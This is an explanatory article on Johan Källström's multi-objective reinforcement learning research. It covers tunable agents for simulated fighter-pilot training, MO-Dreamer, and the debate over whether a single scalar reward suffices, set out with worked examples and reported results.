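# Johan Källström's work on multi-objective reinforcement learning and the case against scalar reward

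## Who Johan Källström is and how learning from several rewards works

Johan Källström is a computer scientist known for his work on multi-objective reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to balance several goals at once. He developed such programs to control the other aircraft in simulated training flights for fighter pilots, and took his doctorate on the subject at Linköping University in Sweden in 2023. Outside military simulation, he has mostly written papers with others, including an introductory guide to the field and "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), in which twelve authors dispute the claim that maximising a single reward is enough to account for intelligence.

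Johan Källström came to research from industry. According to the author note in Källström and Heintz (2019), *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, he has a background in modelling and simulation for flight training systems at Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and a master's degree in applied physics and electrical engineering from Linköping University. By 2019 he was a doctoral student at both Saab and the university. His co-author Fredrik Heintz, who directed the graduate school of WASP, a Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems, calls him "my industrial PhD student" on the university's website.

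The doctoral work had ties to a Saab project that Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, supported with 5 million kronor between November 2017 and December 2021. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, a computing project that Källström led in 2019 and 2020, lists the Saab project as its home page. In Vinnova's *LVC Simulation for Improved Training Efficiency*, the project members say they aimed to automate work that role-players, instructors and scenario operators otherwise do. They also report that difficulties particular to air combat led them to focus more on developing algorithms and less on the trials they had planned with pilots.

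Källström defended his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training* (Källström, 2023), on 8 December 2023 (Linköping University, 2023). The first half examines what instructors and pilots need from synthetic opponents and teammates. A user study found that one of the most important qualities is the ability to adapt behaviour to the phase of training and the individual trainee. The second half proposes two learning agents, T-Actor and MO-Dreamer, designed to adapt in this way.

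### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step, such as the water level behind a dam, and picks an action, such as how far to open the gates. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. In the standard setting this is a scalar reward, a single number that measures how well the agent did at that step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic one picks among actions with set probabilities.

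Källström and Heintz formalise this as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: the states *S*, the actions *A*, the transition probabilities *T*, the reward function *R*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. An agent that maximises return can therefore put up with poor rewards for a while, as a dam operator does who stores water in winter for the irrigation season. Since chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a policy π from state *s* is the average over those runs:

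V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | starting in s, following π ]

The agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to learn from experience. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves that estimate a little towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. It sometimes tries a random action to avoid settling too early on mediocre actions. A table of these estimates would be far too large for an air combat simulation, so a neural network replaces it.

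Any two policies can be ranked from a given starting point by a single number, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning. The learning step works because a return can be split into the immediate reward and the return from the next step onward.

### Replacing the number with a list

A dam operator cares about electricity, irrigation and floods. The usual way to train an agent for such a job is to combine these concerns into one reward, with points for each unit of power, a penalty when farmers go short of water, and a large penalty for a flood. The engineer trains the agent, watches what it does, and changes the numbers if the behaviour looks wrong. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) object to this routine in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, which Källström co-authored with seventeen others. They call it a half-blind search, because the engineer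 sees only the policies that a few guesses produced. The routine also leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that someone else should decide, in this case a government.

Their alternative is a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. If there are *d* objectives, the agent receives **r** = (r₁, …, r_d) at every step, and the value of a policy becomes a list too:

**V**^π = E[ **r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + … ]

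Suppose one policy for the dam has the value (8, 3), with 8 for power and 3 for irrigation, and another has (5, 6). Neither is better as it stands. To choose between them one needs a utility function *u*, which turns the values of several objectives into one number expressing a user's preferences. The simplest kind is linear weighting:

u(**V**) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

The weights are positive and add up to 1. With a weight of 0.7 on power and 0.3 on irrigation, the first policy scores 6.5 and the second 5.3. Swapping the weights changes the scores to 4.5 and 5.7, so the second policy becomes the better choice.

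Some comparisons need no weights at all. A policy worth (5, 2) loses to one worth (8, 3) for any user who wants more of both. In general, **V** dominates **V′** when Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every objective and Vᵢ > V′ᵢ for at least one. The Pareto front is what remains after removing every dominated policy:

PF = { π : no other policy π′ has a value **V**^π′ that dominates **V**^π }

An outcome is Pareto optimal if improving it on one objective means losing on another. The only assumption is that utility rises when one objective improves and none gets worse.

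Linear weighting can miss part of this front. For example, suppose three policies are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), so that none dominates another. With weight *w* on the first objective and 1 − *w* on the second, they score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy, even if the user strongly prefers it. As an engineer adjusts the weights, the agent will jump from one extreme to the other.

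### Letting the user's utility pick the method

Early research in the field mostly tried to compute the whole Pareto front. This is safe because the front contains a best policy for every user whose utility rises with each objective, but the front can be enormous, and much of it may not interest the person who has to choose. Hayes and colleagues recommend starting from the user instead. The designer first collects whatever is known about the user's utility and decides which types of policy are acceptable, then uses both to determine what would count as a solution, and only then chooses an algorithm. If the solution is a set of policies, the designer also needs a way for the user to pick one.

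The problem can become much simpler if the designer knows enough about the objectives. When they are goods for sale on an open market, utility is linear because it is price times quantity. If the prices are also known, the designer can use them as weights to combine the rewards into one number as they arrive, then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. This works because a weighted sum of returns equals the return of the weighted sums. The argument for vector rewards is weakest in this case, and Hayes and colleagues accept the conversion to a scalar reward.

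The types of policy allowed matter because choosing between policies at random can improve the average outcome. A fair coin flip at the start between policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an average of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both rewards. Hayes and colleagues cite a general result by Vamplew and co-authors that if stochastic policies are allowed, mixtures of the policies that linear weighting can find are enough to construct the rest of the Pareto front. This greatly reduces the computation needed. But a patient would probably object to a doctor who chooses medicine at random, and people living below a dam would not want a policy with some chance of emptying the reservoir, however good its average.

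The guide supports its claim that the extra effort is worthwhile by comparing two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. In the earlier study, researchers combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results. In the later one, researchers tried several utility functions and found better policies. One application doesn't show how often tuning a single reward gives much worse results, but this one fits the guide's complaint fairly closely, since the first team had no way of seeing the better policies it had missed.

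In *Utility-based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale, Hayes and colleagues (2024) propose extending the approach to problems with only one reward by keeping the environment's reward separate from the user's utility, for example to take account of risk. Källström is one of the paper's twelve authors, and it was the newest paper listed on his dblp bibliography page, *Johan Källström*, in May 2024.

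### Average outcomes and single outcomes

The coin flip raises a question that hardly arises with scalar reward: should the utility function apply to the average outcome or to each outcome separately? Scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average outcome over many episodes, an episode being one complete run of the task. Expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average of the utilities of single episodes. In symbols, with **G** for the vector of returns from one episode:

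SER = u( E[**G**] )

ESR = E[ u(**G**) ]

The three earlier policies are A, B and C, and D is the coin flip between A and B. The user cares about balance, so utility is the smaller of the two numbers.

| Policy | Outcome of an episode | Average outcome | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | always (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| C | always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
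| D | (10, 0) or (0, 10), by coin flip | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Under SER the best policy is D, which scores 5 against 4 for C. Under ESR it is C, which scores 4 against 0, because every run of D scores zero on one objective. The two criteria agree if utility is linear. With equal weights, D scores 5 and C scores 4 under both. D also dominates C on average outcomes, so a designer who computes the Pareto front from those averages discards C, the policy that an ESR user wants.

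The right criterion depends on how the user gets utility from the policy. As a rule of thumb, Hayes and colleagues suggest SER if the policy will run many times and ESR if it will run once or a few times, as with a patient's treatment. Their own commuting example shows that the number of runs isn't the deciding factor. An employee with flexible hours can make up for a late day with an early one, so SER fits. An employee who is fined for each late arrival travels just as often but needs ESR, because early days don't cancel the fines.

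ESR is also harder to learn. With a non-linear utility function, an episode's utility is generally not the utility of the rewards so far plus the utility of the rewards to come. Suppose utility is the smaller of the two numbers, and an agent has already collected (4, 0) and can finish with either (0, 4) or (3, 3). Taken alone, (3, 3) has the higher utility. But over the whole episode, finishing with (0, 4) gives (4, 4) and utility 4, while finishing with (3, 3) gives (7, 3) and utility 3. An agent must therefore take account of what it has already earned to choose correctly. Standard methods such as Q-learning rely on separating past and future rewards, so many of them can't optimise ESR without changes. In 2022, Hayes and colleagues described ESR as badly understudied in reinforcement learning. In *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*,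 Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025) found that existing algorithms for the problem still learned inefficiently and often ended with poor policies.

### From known preferences to changing ones

Hayes and colleagues distinguish six scenarios by when the utility function becomes known. In the simplest, the user can state the function before training, so the agent needs to learn only one policy. Even this case may not reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning, because converting a non-linear utility function into a scalar reward can make the problem intractable.

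Often the utility function isn't available that early. A wind farm operator wants more power and less wear on the turbines, but can't put a price on wear while the link between control actions and damage is poorly understood. The agent then learns a coverage set, a set of policies with at least one best policy for each utility function the user might have, and the operator selects from it once the function is clear. In a closely related scenario, decision support, the user never writes the function down. A local council deciding about a reservoir can look at the available policies and their effects on farmers and lakeside residents, and vote for one. In an interactive version, the agent asks the user about preferences during training. A traveller who can't say how many minutes comfort is worth can still rank a few proposed journeys, and the agent infers the preferences from the rankings.

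In the two remaining scenarios, preferences change after training. Under a dynamic utility function they change repeatedly, as when a new government takes over a fifteen-year plan for buying military equipment. An agent with a single policy would have to relearn after each change and would perform badly in the meantime. An agent that has prepared a suitable set of policies can switch at once, and a finite set can cover infinitely many utility functions. In the last scenario, review and adjust, people can revise the objectives as well as the preferences among them.

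Pilot training combines elements of decision support and changing utility, because an instructor wants different opponents for different trainees and for the same trainee a month later. In his description of *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Agent-Based Simulation*, a computing project from 2022 and 2023, Källström also argues for going beyond linear weights because he considers non-linear utility functions necessary for modelling how humans make decisions. He expected that combining different rewards with different utility functions would produce varied synthetic pilots and so make training less predictable.

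## Agents for pilot training whose priorities can be changed

Human role-players give instructors the opponents they want, because they adapt to the trainee's skill and sometimes make a small deliberate mistake for the trainee to exploit. But they tie up staff and expensive simulators. Computer-controlled aircraft cost less, but engineers usually write their behaviour by hand, and it often seems scripted and predictable. An instructor who wants different behaviour may have to ask a simulator engineer and wait. Källström, Granlund and Heintz (2022), in *Design of simulation-based pilot training systems using machine learning agents*, describe this problem and report what pilots would want from learning agents.

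They interviewed three pilots and surveyed 25. The pilots were experienced fighter pilots from the Swedish Air Force and test pilots from Saab. Survey respondents scored nine statements from 1 to 10 for each of three types of training. In basic training, pilots learn to fly and operate an unfamiliar aircraft. In tactical procedure training, they practise with sensors, data links and weapons in typical situations, and in mission training, they work in teams on whole missions.

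The pilots' preferences depended on the type of training. The median score for a challenging opponent was low for basic training and high for the other two types. Advanced tactics and an element of surprise also became more important as training progressed. In the interviews, pilots explained that unpredictable opponents can distract someone who is still learning a new sensor. Some needs stayed the same throughout, such as being able to explain an agent's decisions at the debriefing.

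None of the nine statements was directly about adjustable behaviour. The case for it is based on these differences and on the interviews, in which pilots said they needed to fit an agent's performance to the trainee and the scenario. Källström and colleagues caution that such a small sample may not represent pilots in general.

The same paper reports an experiment in which people flew alongside learning agents. Three aircraft had to intercept intruders and escort them out of protected airspace. The researchers trained three agents on a shared reward for keeping a defender close to every intruder, then moved them to a more compact scenario and replaced one agent with a human. The three participants, all simulator engineers, flew five runs each. Two were experienced pilots, though not fighter pilots.

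Teams of people and agents succeeded 80% of the time, as did teams of agents alone, but with so few runs this is weak evidence that the agents were as good as people. When two aircraft chased the same intruder, people were quicker to resolve the conflict. People also mostly flew straight, while the agents kept turning, probably because nothing in the reward discouraged abrupt manoeuvres. Correcting this would mean changing the reward or the available actions and retraining the agents.

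### The tunable agent

Källström and Heintz's 2019 paper, *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a tunable agent that avoids such retraining. The agent, which became T-Actor in Källström's thesis, takes the weights of its objectives as an input, so a user can change its behaviour after training.

At the start of each training episode, the program draws a weight for each objective at random from a set range. At every step, the environment reports a list of events **e**, with a 1 for each event that has just happened and a 0 for each that hasn't. The agent turns this list into a single reward by linear weighting. A neural network receives both the state of the environment and the current weights:

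input = [s₁, …, s_M, w₁, …, w_N]

The network estimates the return for each possible action from this input. It trains on similar situations under many different weights, so it learns how the best action depends on the weights. After training, the user enters the weights and the agent acts on them without further learning. Some of the weights in these experiments are penalties, so they can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

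Källström and Heintz tried this in a traffic gridworld, a simulated map of eight by eight squares. The agent had to collect two items on either side of a road where cars drove up and down. It could cross the road, which broke the traffic rules and risked collisions, or take a longer way round. Its weights covered time, collected items, steps on the road and collisions.

When set to be safe, the agent took 28.6 steps on average and had almost no collisions, compared with 14.2 steps and 2.14 collisions when set to be fast. A rough calculation shows that each behaviour suited its weights. Crossing the road saved about 14 steps but involved about six steps on the road and two collisions. The fast weights deducted 10 points for each step taken, each step on the road and each collision, so crossing saved about 144 points and lost about 82. Under the safe weights, crossing saved only 14 points and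 lost about 228.

For comparison, the researchers trained a separate agent with fixed weights for each setting. The table gives average steps, followed by average collisions.

| Setting | Tunable, 20 million training steps | Tunable, 10 million | Fixed, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 28.6 / 0.00 | 33.8 / 0.00 | 28.3 / 0.00 |
| Slow and safe | 25.3 / 0.26 | 26.9 / 0.16 | 22.6 / 0.15 |
| Fast and safe | 20.9 / 0.44 | 21.8 / 0.66 | 21.0 / 0.26 |
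| Fast | 14.2 / 2.14 | 14.2 / 1.98 | 28.7 / 0.86 |

One tunable agent covered four settings that each had their own fixed agent. The fixed agents did as well or slightly better in three of them. The exception was the fast setting, where the fixed agent often took the longer route because it had settled on a mediocre policy. Its results varied a lot across only five training runs, so this isn't strong evidence that training on many weights helps an agent learn. The tunable agent's best-known figures also come from twice as much training. After 10 million steps, its safe version was slower than the fixed agent and sometimes failed to collect both items.

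A second gridworld tested competitiveness. The tunable agent shared the map with another agent whose only goal was to collect the three red items. When the weights rewarded the tunable agent for red items and penalised it for anything the other agent collected, it took 1.43 red items on average. When the weights gave it nothing for red items and a bonus for what the other agent collected, it took an average of 0.06.

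Only one agent was learning in these tests. *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (O'Callaghan and Mannion, 2021) extended the design to two predators that learned at the same time to hunt a randomly moving prey. Each predator had one weight for catching the prey alone and another for catching it with a partner nearby. Team captures rose with the weight on teamwork, even at weights that weren't used in training. The effect also held when the researchers added a third predator, although each had trained with only one partner. Fixed agents again did slightly better, which O'Callaghan and Mannion consider a natural trade-off for a much wider range of behaviour. The test came from another university, although Mannion later co-wrote "Scalar reward is not enough" with Källström.

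### Two air combat simulations

In *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Källström and Heintz moved from gridworlds to a high-fidelity simulator that is part of an operational training system. They ran two experiments in it, and only the second involved adjustable priorities.

The first was a reconnaissance task in which two aircraft had to visit three locations as quickly as possible. The agents earned points only when they reached a location, and lost a point every second. Such sparse rewards are attractive for training challenging opponents, because they leave agents free to find tactics their designers didn't think of. But an agent may rarely receive a reward to learn from.

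Agents that trained on the full search area from the start scored −587 on average. Two aircraft that found nothing before time ran out would score −600, so these agents had learned almost nothing. Other agents started with a small search area and moved on to larger ones. The best of them scored −146 on the full task, with a standard deviation of 136. Agents trained only on a small area scored −454 on the full one. The gradual schedule helped because the agents met harder versions of the task while they were still learning.

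In the second experiment, two aircraft had to reach a defended target. They could save time by flying straight there, or fly more safely by first moving into a position where one could protect the other. As with the tunable agent, the researchers varied the relative weight of time and safety during training and gave it to the agents as an input. After training, they tested three values of the weight.

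They also compared two learning algorithms. Both train an actor, which chooses actions, with the help of a critic, which estimates how good those actions are. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), each agent learns alone and treats the other as part of the environment. This makes learning harder, because the environment seems to change whenever the other agent changes its policy. In MADDPG, the multi-agent version, each critic uses all the agents' observations and actions during training. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations.

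The table gives average scores and standard deviations. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Weight on time | MADDPG, safety | MADDPG, time | DDPG, safety | DDPG, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −358.1 ± 271.3 | −396.4 ± 76.8 | −507.2 ± 348.6 | −346.6 ± 68.5 |
| 0.5 | −399.5 ± 272.5 | −349.6 ± 57.4 | −525.1 ± 342.3 | −338.0 ± 62.8 |
| 0.8 | −485.1 ± 311.6 | −339.0 ± 55.9 | −561.6 ± 372.3 | −337.7 ± 64.7 |

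With MADDPG, the average scores changed in the intended direction at every setting. The time score subtracts one point per second for each aircraft, which implies that missions took about 198 seconds at the safest setting and about 170 at the fastest. With DDPG, the difference was only about four seconds. MADDPG also learned much faster, levelling off after about 10,000 episodes, while DDPG needed more than 40,000 to reach a similar level.

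The scores vary widely, however. Moving the weight from one end of its range to the other changed MADDPG's average safety score by 127 points, less than half the standard deviation at either end. Random starting positions probably account for some of this variation. Even so, an instructor who chose the safe setting would get safer flying on average but couldn't rely on it in a particular session.

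### Rehearsing different preferences

The tunable agent needs millions of practice steps, which is a problem when each step is slow or expensive. In the 2022 design for a training system, Källström and colleagues also imagine a second agent that tracks each trainee's progress and adjusts the synthetic pilots to match. The synthetic pilots' priorities could then change often. *Model-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Utility Functions* (Källström and Heintz, 2023) addresses a similar problem with MO-Dreamer, an agent that prepares for new utility functions by practising in a learned model of its environment.

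MO-Dreamer builds on DreamerV2, an earlier agent for video games. MO-Dreamer acts in the real environment and stores what happened, along with the weights on its objectives at the time. It uses these records to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next and the reward for each objective. It then picks a situation from its records and plays out the next 15 steps inside the model. It can use the weights it had at the time, the current weights or, early in training, weights it has never used. A record of a trip to one mine can therefore help it learn what to do when another ore is worth more.

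An agent trained on recorded episodes may forget how to serve preferences that it hasn't met for a while. MO-Dreamer therefore keeps a store of episodes with varied outcomes. When the store is full, MO-Dreamer moves the episode that adds least to this variety to a second store, where new episodes eventually replace the oldest ones.

Källström and Heintz measured performance by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable utility. If **V\*** is the best achievable list of values for the weights **w**, and **g** is the return the agent actually got, then:

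regret = **w** · **V\*** − **w** · **g**

One test was Minecart, a standard benchmark in which a cart fetches two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel. When the weights changed every episode, MO-Dreamer's average regret was 0.066, against 0.122 for the better of two baselines that learned without a world model. When the weights changed every 1,000 episodes, the figures were 0.061 and 0.129. The best possible result in Minecart isn't known, so the researchers estimated it from a hand-designed strategy and the agents' best results.

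They also removed parts of MO-Dreamer to see which ones mattered. Without the imagined weights, regret rose from 0.061 to 0.092 when preferences changed rarely, but only from 0.066 to 0.068 when they changed every episode. This is probably because an agent whose preferences keep changing already gets varied practice.

The results were less favourable on Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine chooses between nearby treasures and more valuable ones further away. MO-Dreamer learned quickly and had lower regret over the whole experiment, at 0.650 against 0.771 when weights changed every episode. But it ended up with worse policies, and after the first fifth of the experiment its average regret was 0.459, against 0.330 for the better baseline. A few very poor runs worsened its results, and Källström and Heintz suspect that it stored too few trips to the deeper treasures. They didn't test MO-Dreamer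 on air combat in this paper.

### Beyond linear weights

All of these adjustable agents used linear weighting. The 2019 and 2020 agents combined their objectives into a single number at every step, which works only if utility is linear. The user could change the weights, but the agents learned through ordinary reinforcement learning with that number as the reward. MO-Dreamer's critic keeps a separate value for each objective, but its actor still learns from their weighted sum.

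This limitation matters for pilot training. Källström and colleagues argue that a fighter pilot's utility isn't linear, since safety may matter infinitely more than anything else until survival is likely enough. A fixed weight can't represent such a threshold, because it sets the same trade-off between safety and time however dangerous the situation is. They also favour ESR, which applies utility to each mission separately, because pilots want to survive every mission, not just do well on average. Their adjustable agents from 2019 and 2020 couldn't represent either preference.

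Peng and colleagues later made progress on part of this problem with a method for non-linear utility under ESR. The agent tracks the rewards it has already collected, and its critic uses that running total and the current state to estimate the utility of the finished episode. In one test, the agent moves along two parallel rails, each of which gives reward for a different objective, and its utility depends on the smaller total. The method outperformed two earlier ones in this test and in another small environment. However, it learns for one known utility function, so an instructor couldn't adjust it as freely as a tunable agent.

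Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied utility functions that are non-linear and change over time. They describe earlier work on changing preferences as limited to linear utility. Their method turns each utility function into a grid of numbers and uses these to strengthen or weaken connections in the agent's network. The agent then uses similar parts of the network for similar preferences, which helps it reuse what it has learned.

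The method beat the alternatives in three of four test environments. In one, a map with four rooms, its final average utility over a large set of randomly generated preferences was 0.768, against 0.638 for the next best method. The gains were smaller on Minecart and Deep Sea Treasure. In the fourth environment, which had six objectives, all the agents got stuck on early policies and hardly adapted.

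Research on multiple agents with multiple objectives has also advanced, though it still uses linear weights. In *MOMA-AC*, Callaghan, Mason and Mannion (2025) split the joints of simulated walking robots among up to six agents, which in most tasks had to balance speed against energy use. A single network learned to act for all the agents at any weighting, and the agents shared a critic during training. The better version of the system showed no significant loss of performance as the number of agents grew. It also beat agents that learned independently, just as MADDPG had beaten DDPG in 2020.

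*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that connects trained air combat agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. People can fly with or against the agents from a cockpit with a joystick. The agents' behaviour varies because one policy chooses between three others, trained separately for attacking, gaining a good position and defending. Each policy maximises a scalar reward, and the system has no weights for an instructor to set. The researchers still plan to collect feedback from real pilots.

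## Whether one number can express every goal

Källström and his co-authors trained their adjustable agents on weighted sums, although they doubt that a weighted sum can express what a fighter pilot wants. Similar doubts led them to dispute *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). In that paper, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, propose that an agent's intelligence, and every ability it involves, can be explained as a way of getting as much reward as possible.

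Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose only aim is to avoid hunger. To do that in a forest, it has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. None of these abilities needs a goal of its own. They call this idea the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence in practice. One of their main examples is AlphaZero, which received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing, and learned openings, tactics and endgames from that reward alone.

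An older idea, the reward hypothesis, holds that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of scalar rewards. Silver and colleagues warn against confusing it with their own hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing one goal. They suggest that even a reward for collecting round pebbles might be enough to produce those abilities. A goal that no scalar reward can express would therefore refute the older hypothesis but not necessarily theirs.

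"Reward Is Enough" claims that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-averse or risk-seeking preferences. It also treats multi-objective learning as a special case, and says that solutions to special cases don't usually generalise.

### The reply

In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), including Källström, object to the assumption that the reward can be a single number. They argue that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives and that a scalar reward must either ignore all but one of them or combine them. If it combines them by linear weighting, there are good policies that no choice of weights will produce.

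"Scalar reward is not enough" argues that a vector reward helps an agent adapt when its goals change. Suppose the operator of a dam gives power a weight of 0.7 and irrigation 0.3. One policy scores 8 for power and 3 for irrigation, and another scores 5 and 10. Both have a weighted sum of 6.5, so an agent that sees only the sum can't tell them apart. If the operator swaps the weights, the sums become 4.5 and 8.5. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch to the better policy at once, while one that saw only the sum has to start learning again. Being able to switch is useful, but it doesn't always require a vector reward. Källström's tunable agent learned from a single weighted reward and could still adapt, because it also saw the weights and had trained with many different ones.

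Each side considers its own approach the general one. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also works for scalars, but not the reverse. This is true by definition, but an agent with a vector reward still needs a utility function to choose a policy, and that function ranks policies by a single number. The two sides still disagree about whether that number can always be a sum of rewards collected step by step.

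Silver and colleagues discuss seven abilities. Vamplew and colleagues accept that scalar reward can produce two of them, imitation and the combined ability of knowledge and learning. They also accept that it can produce language, though not the full human use of it, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They dispute that it is enough for perception, social intelligence and generalisation to new tasks, and they discuss general intelligence mainly in connection with safety.

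The case Källström and his coauthors make about perception seems weak. They note that gathering information has drawbacks, which an agent must weigh against the harm a mistake could do. But a squirrel could learn when to stop eating and look for predators from a single reward for survival. On social intelligence, they point out that ordinary games always have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, while games with several objectives may not. This makes such games harder to analyse, but it doesn't show that an agent with a scalar reward couldn't learn to cooperate in one.

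### Policies that no weights select

The reply is right about linear weighting, as policies A, B and C from the earlier example show. They are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). C never has the highest weighted score, whatever the weights, because an even mixture of A and B is worth (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. The mixture's score is the average of A's and B's, so at least one of them scores as high as the mixture and therefore higher than C.

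The same argument works whenever some mixture of other policies beats a policy's value **V** on every objective. If the mixture has probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then for any weights **w**:

**w** · **V** < p₁(**w** · **V**₁) + … + pₙ(**w** · **V**ₙ) ≤ max(**w** · **V**₁, …, **w** · **V**ₙ)

On a graph of the Pareto front, these policies lie where the front curves inwards.

However, a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the original objectives. An engineer who already knows that C is the right policy can give a reward of 1 for every action C would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. Silver and colleagues also accept that a suitable reward can produce any behaviour, but they intend their hypothesis as a much stronger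 claim.

The result also depends on what the weights apply to. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out that if the vector has one entry for each state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 for the rest, linear weights can express any reward that depends on the state. The weights are then a list of the rewards for every state, and someone still has to work out what those rewards should be.

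### Balance within each episode

Suppose the user wants balance in every episode, so that ESR applies and utility is the smaller of the two totals. The designer can give no reward until the episode ends, then give a reward equal to the smaller total. Without discounting, the expected return equals the ESR. C has an expected return of 4, while A, B and the coin flip between them have 0, which is the ranking the user wants.

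The designer can reward the agent at each step, rather than only at the end, by giving it the change in utility since the previous step. These rewards add up to the utility of the final totals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a more general form of this construction in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

But the agent does need to remember its totals. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe a task in which an agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance and then chooses one of the same two rewards. If it remembers the first reward, it can always finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If it doesn't, it chooses wrongly half the time and its utility averages 2.

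The agent needs this information after training too, which Vamplew and Foale say researchers had overlooked. A robot may learn to fold clothes in a laboratory where extra cameras and motion sensors measure its reward, and then work somewhere without them. It could estimate its rewards instead, but this can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent in the previous example could choose a safe route that always ends in (3, 3). If it can observe its rewards, it should ignore the safe route and get 4, but if it knows only that the first reward averages (2, 2), it should take the safe route and get 3.

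Agents with vector rewards need their totals just as much, so this need isn't an argument against scalar reward in particular. A drawback of scalar reward is that the designer has to choose the utility function before training.

### Balance on average

Under SER, the coin flip is the best policy, with a utility of 5 against 0 for A and 0 for B. No additive scalar reward can reproduce this ranking. Half the coin flip's episodes are episodes of A and the other half are episodes of B. If J is the expected return under any such reward, then:

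J(coin flip) = ½J(A) + ½J(B) ≤ max(J(A), J(B))

Choosing between two policies by coin flip can never score higher than both of them. Tracking totals within an episode doesn't help, because the user cares about the average across episodes. The argument holds whenever the reward depends on what happens in the episode and not on the coin.

A defender of scalar reward could respond by making the episode longer. Mertens and colleagues illustrate SER with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. The company could treat a day's work as one episode. If 100 runs of the earlier task count as one episode, alternating between A and B gives (500, 500), for a utility of 500, while using C every time gives 400. Flipping a coin before each run gives about 460 on average, because the two sides rarely come up equally often. A single reward at the end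 would rank both mixtures above C, as the user wants. But this works only if the policy runs many times. The agent also has to carry its totals from one run to the next and learn from very delayed feedback.

### Absolute priorities

Vamplew and colleagues also say that no scalar can represent lexicographic preferences, in which one objective has absolute priority and the next only breaks ties. But a weighted sum can represent them if the user has only finitely many policies to compare and the first objective has a large enough weight. Suppose safety comes first, and three policies are worth (8, 3), (8, 1) and (7, 100). With a weight of 100 on safety and 1 on the other objective, they score 803, 801 and 800, which is the right order. In general, if the second objective has a weight of 1, the weight on the first is large enough if it exceeds the largest difference on the second objective divided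 by the smallest non-zero difference on the first.

Putting a large weight on safety stops working if the agent can choose at random with any probabilities it likes, because differences in safety can then be arbitrarily small. Compare a policy worth (8, 0), with safety listed first, to a lottery that gives (7, 0) with a small probability ε and (8, 1) otherwise. The lottery's average is (8 − ε, 1 − ε), so a user who puts safety first always rejects it. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the weight on safety exceeds (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 if ε is 0.01 and 999 if ε is 0.001, so no single weight is large enough for every lottery. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in general for stochastic policies, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree.

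Even then, a large enough weight can identify the best policy in a finite Markov decision process, because one of the finitely many deterministic policies is always optimal. But it can't rank all the other policies correctly. Skalse and Abate think the full ranking matters because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the policies they do find.

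### What the theorems cover

Most of the formal results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation or latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward can express. Doina Precup and Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is enough".

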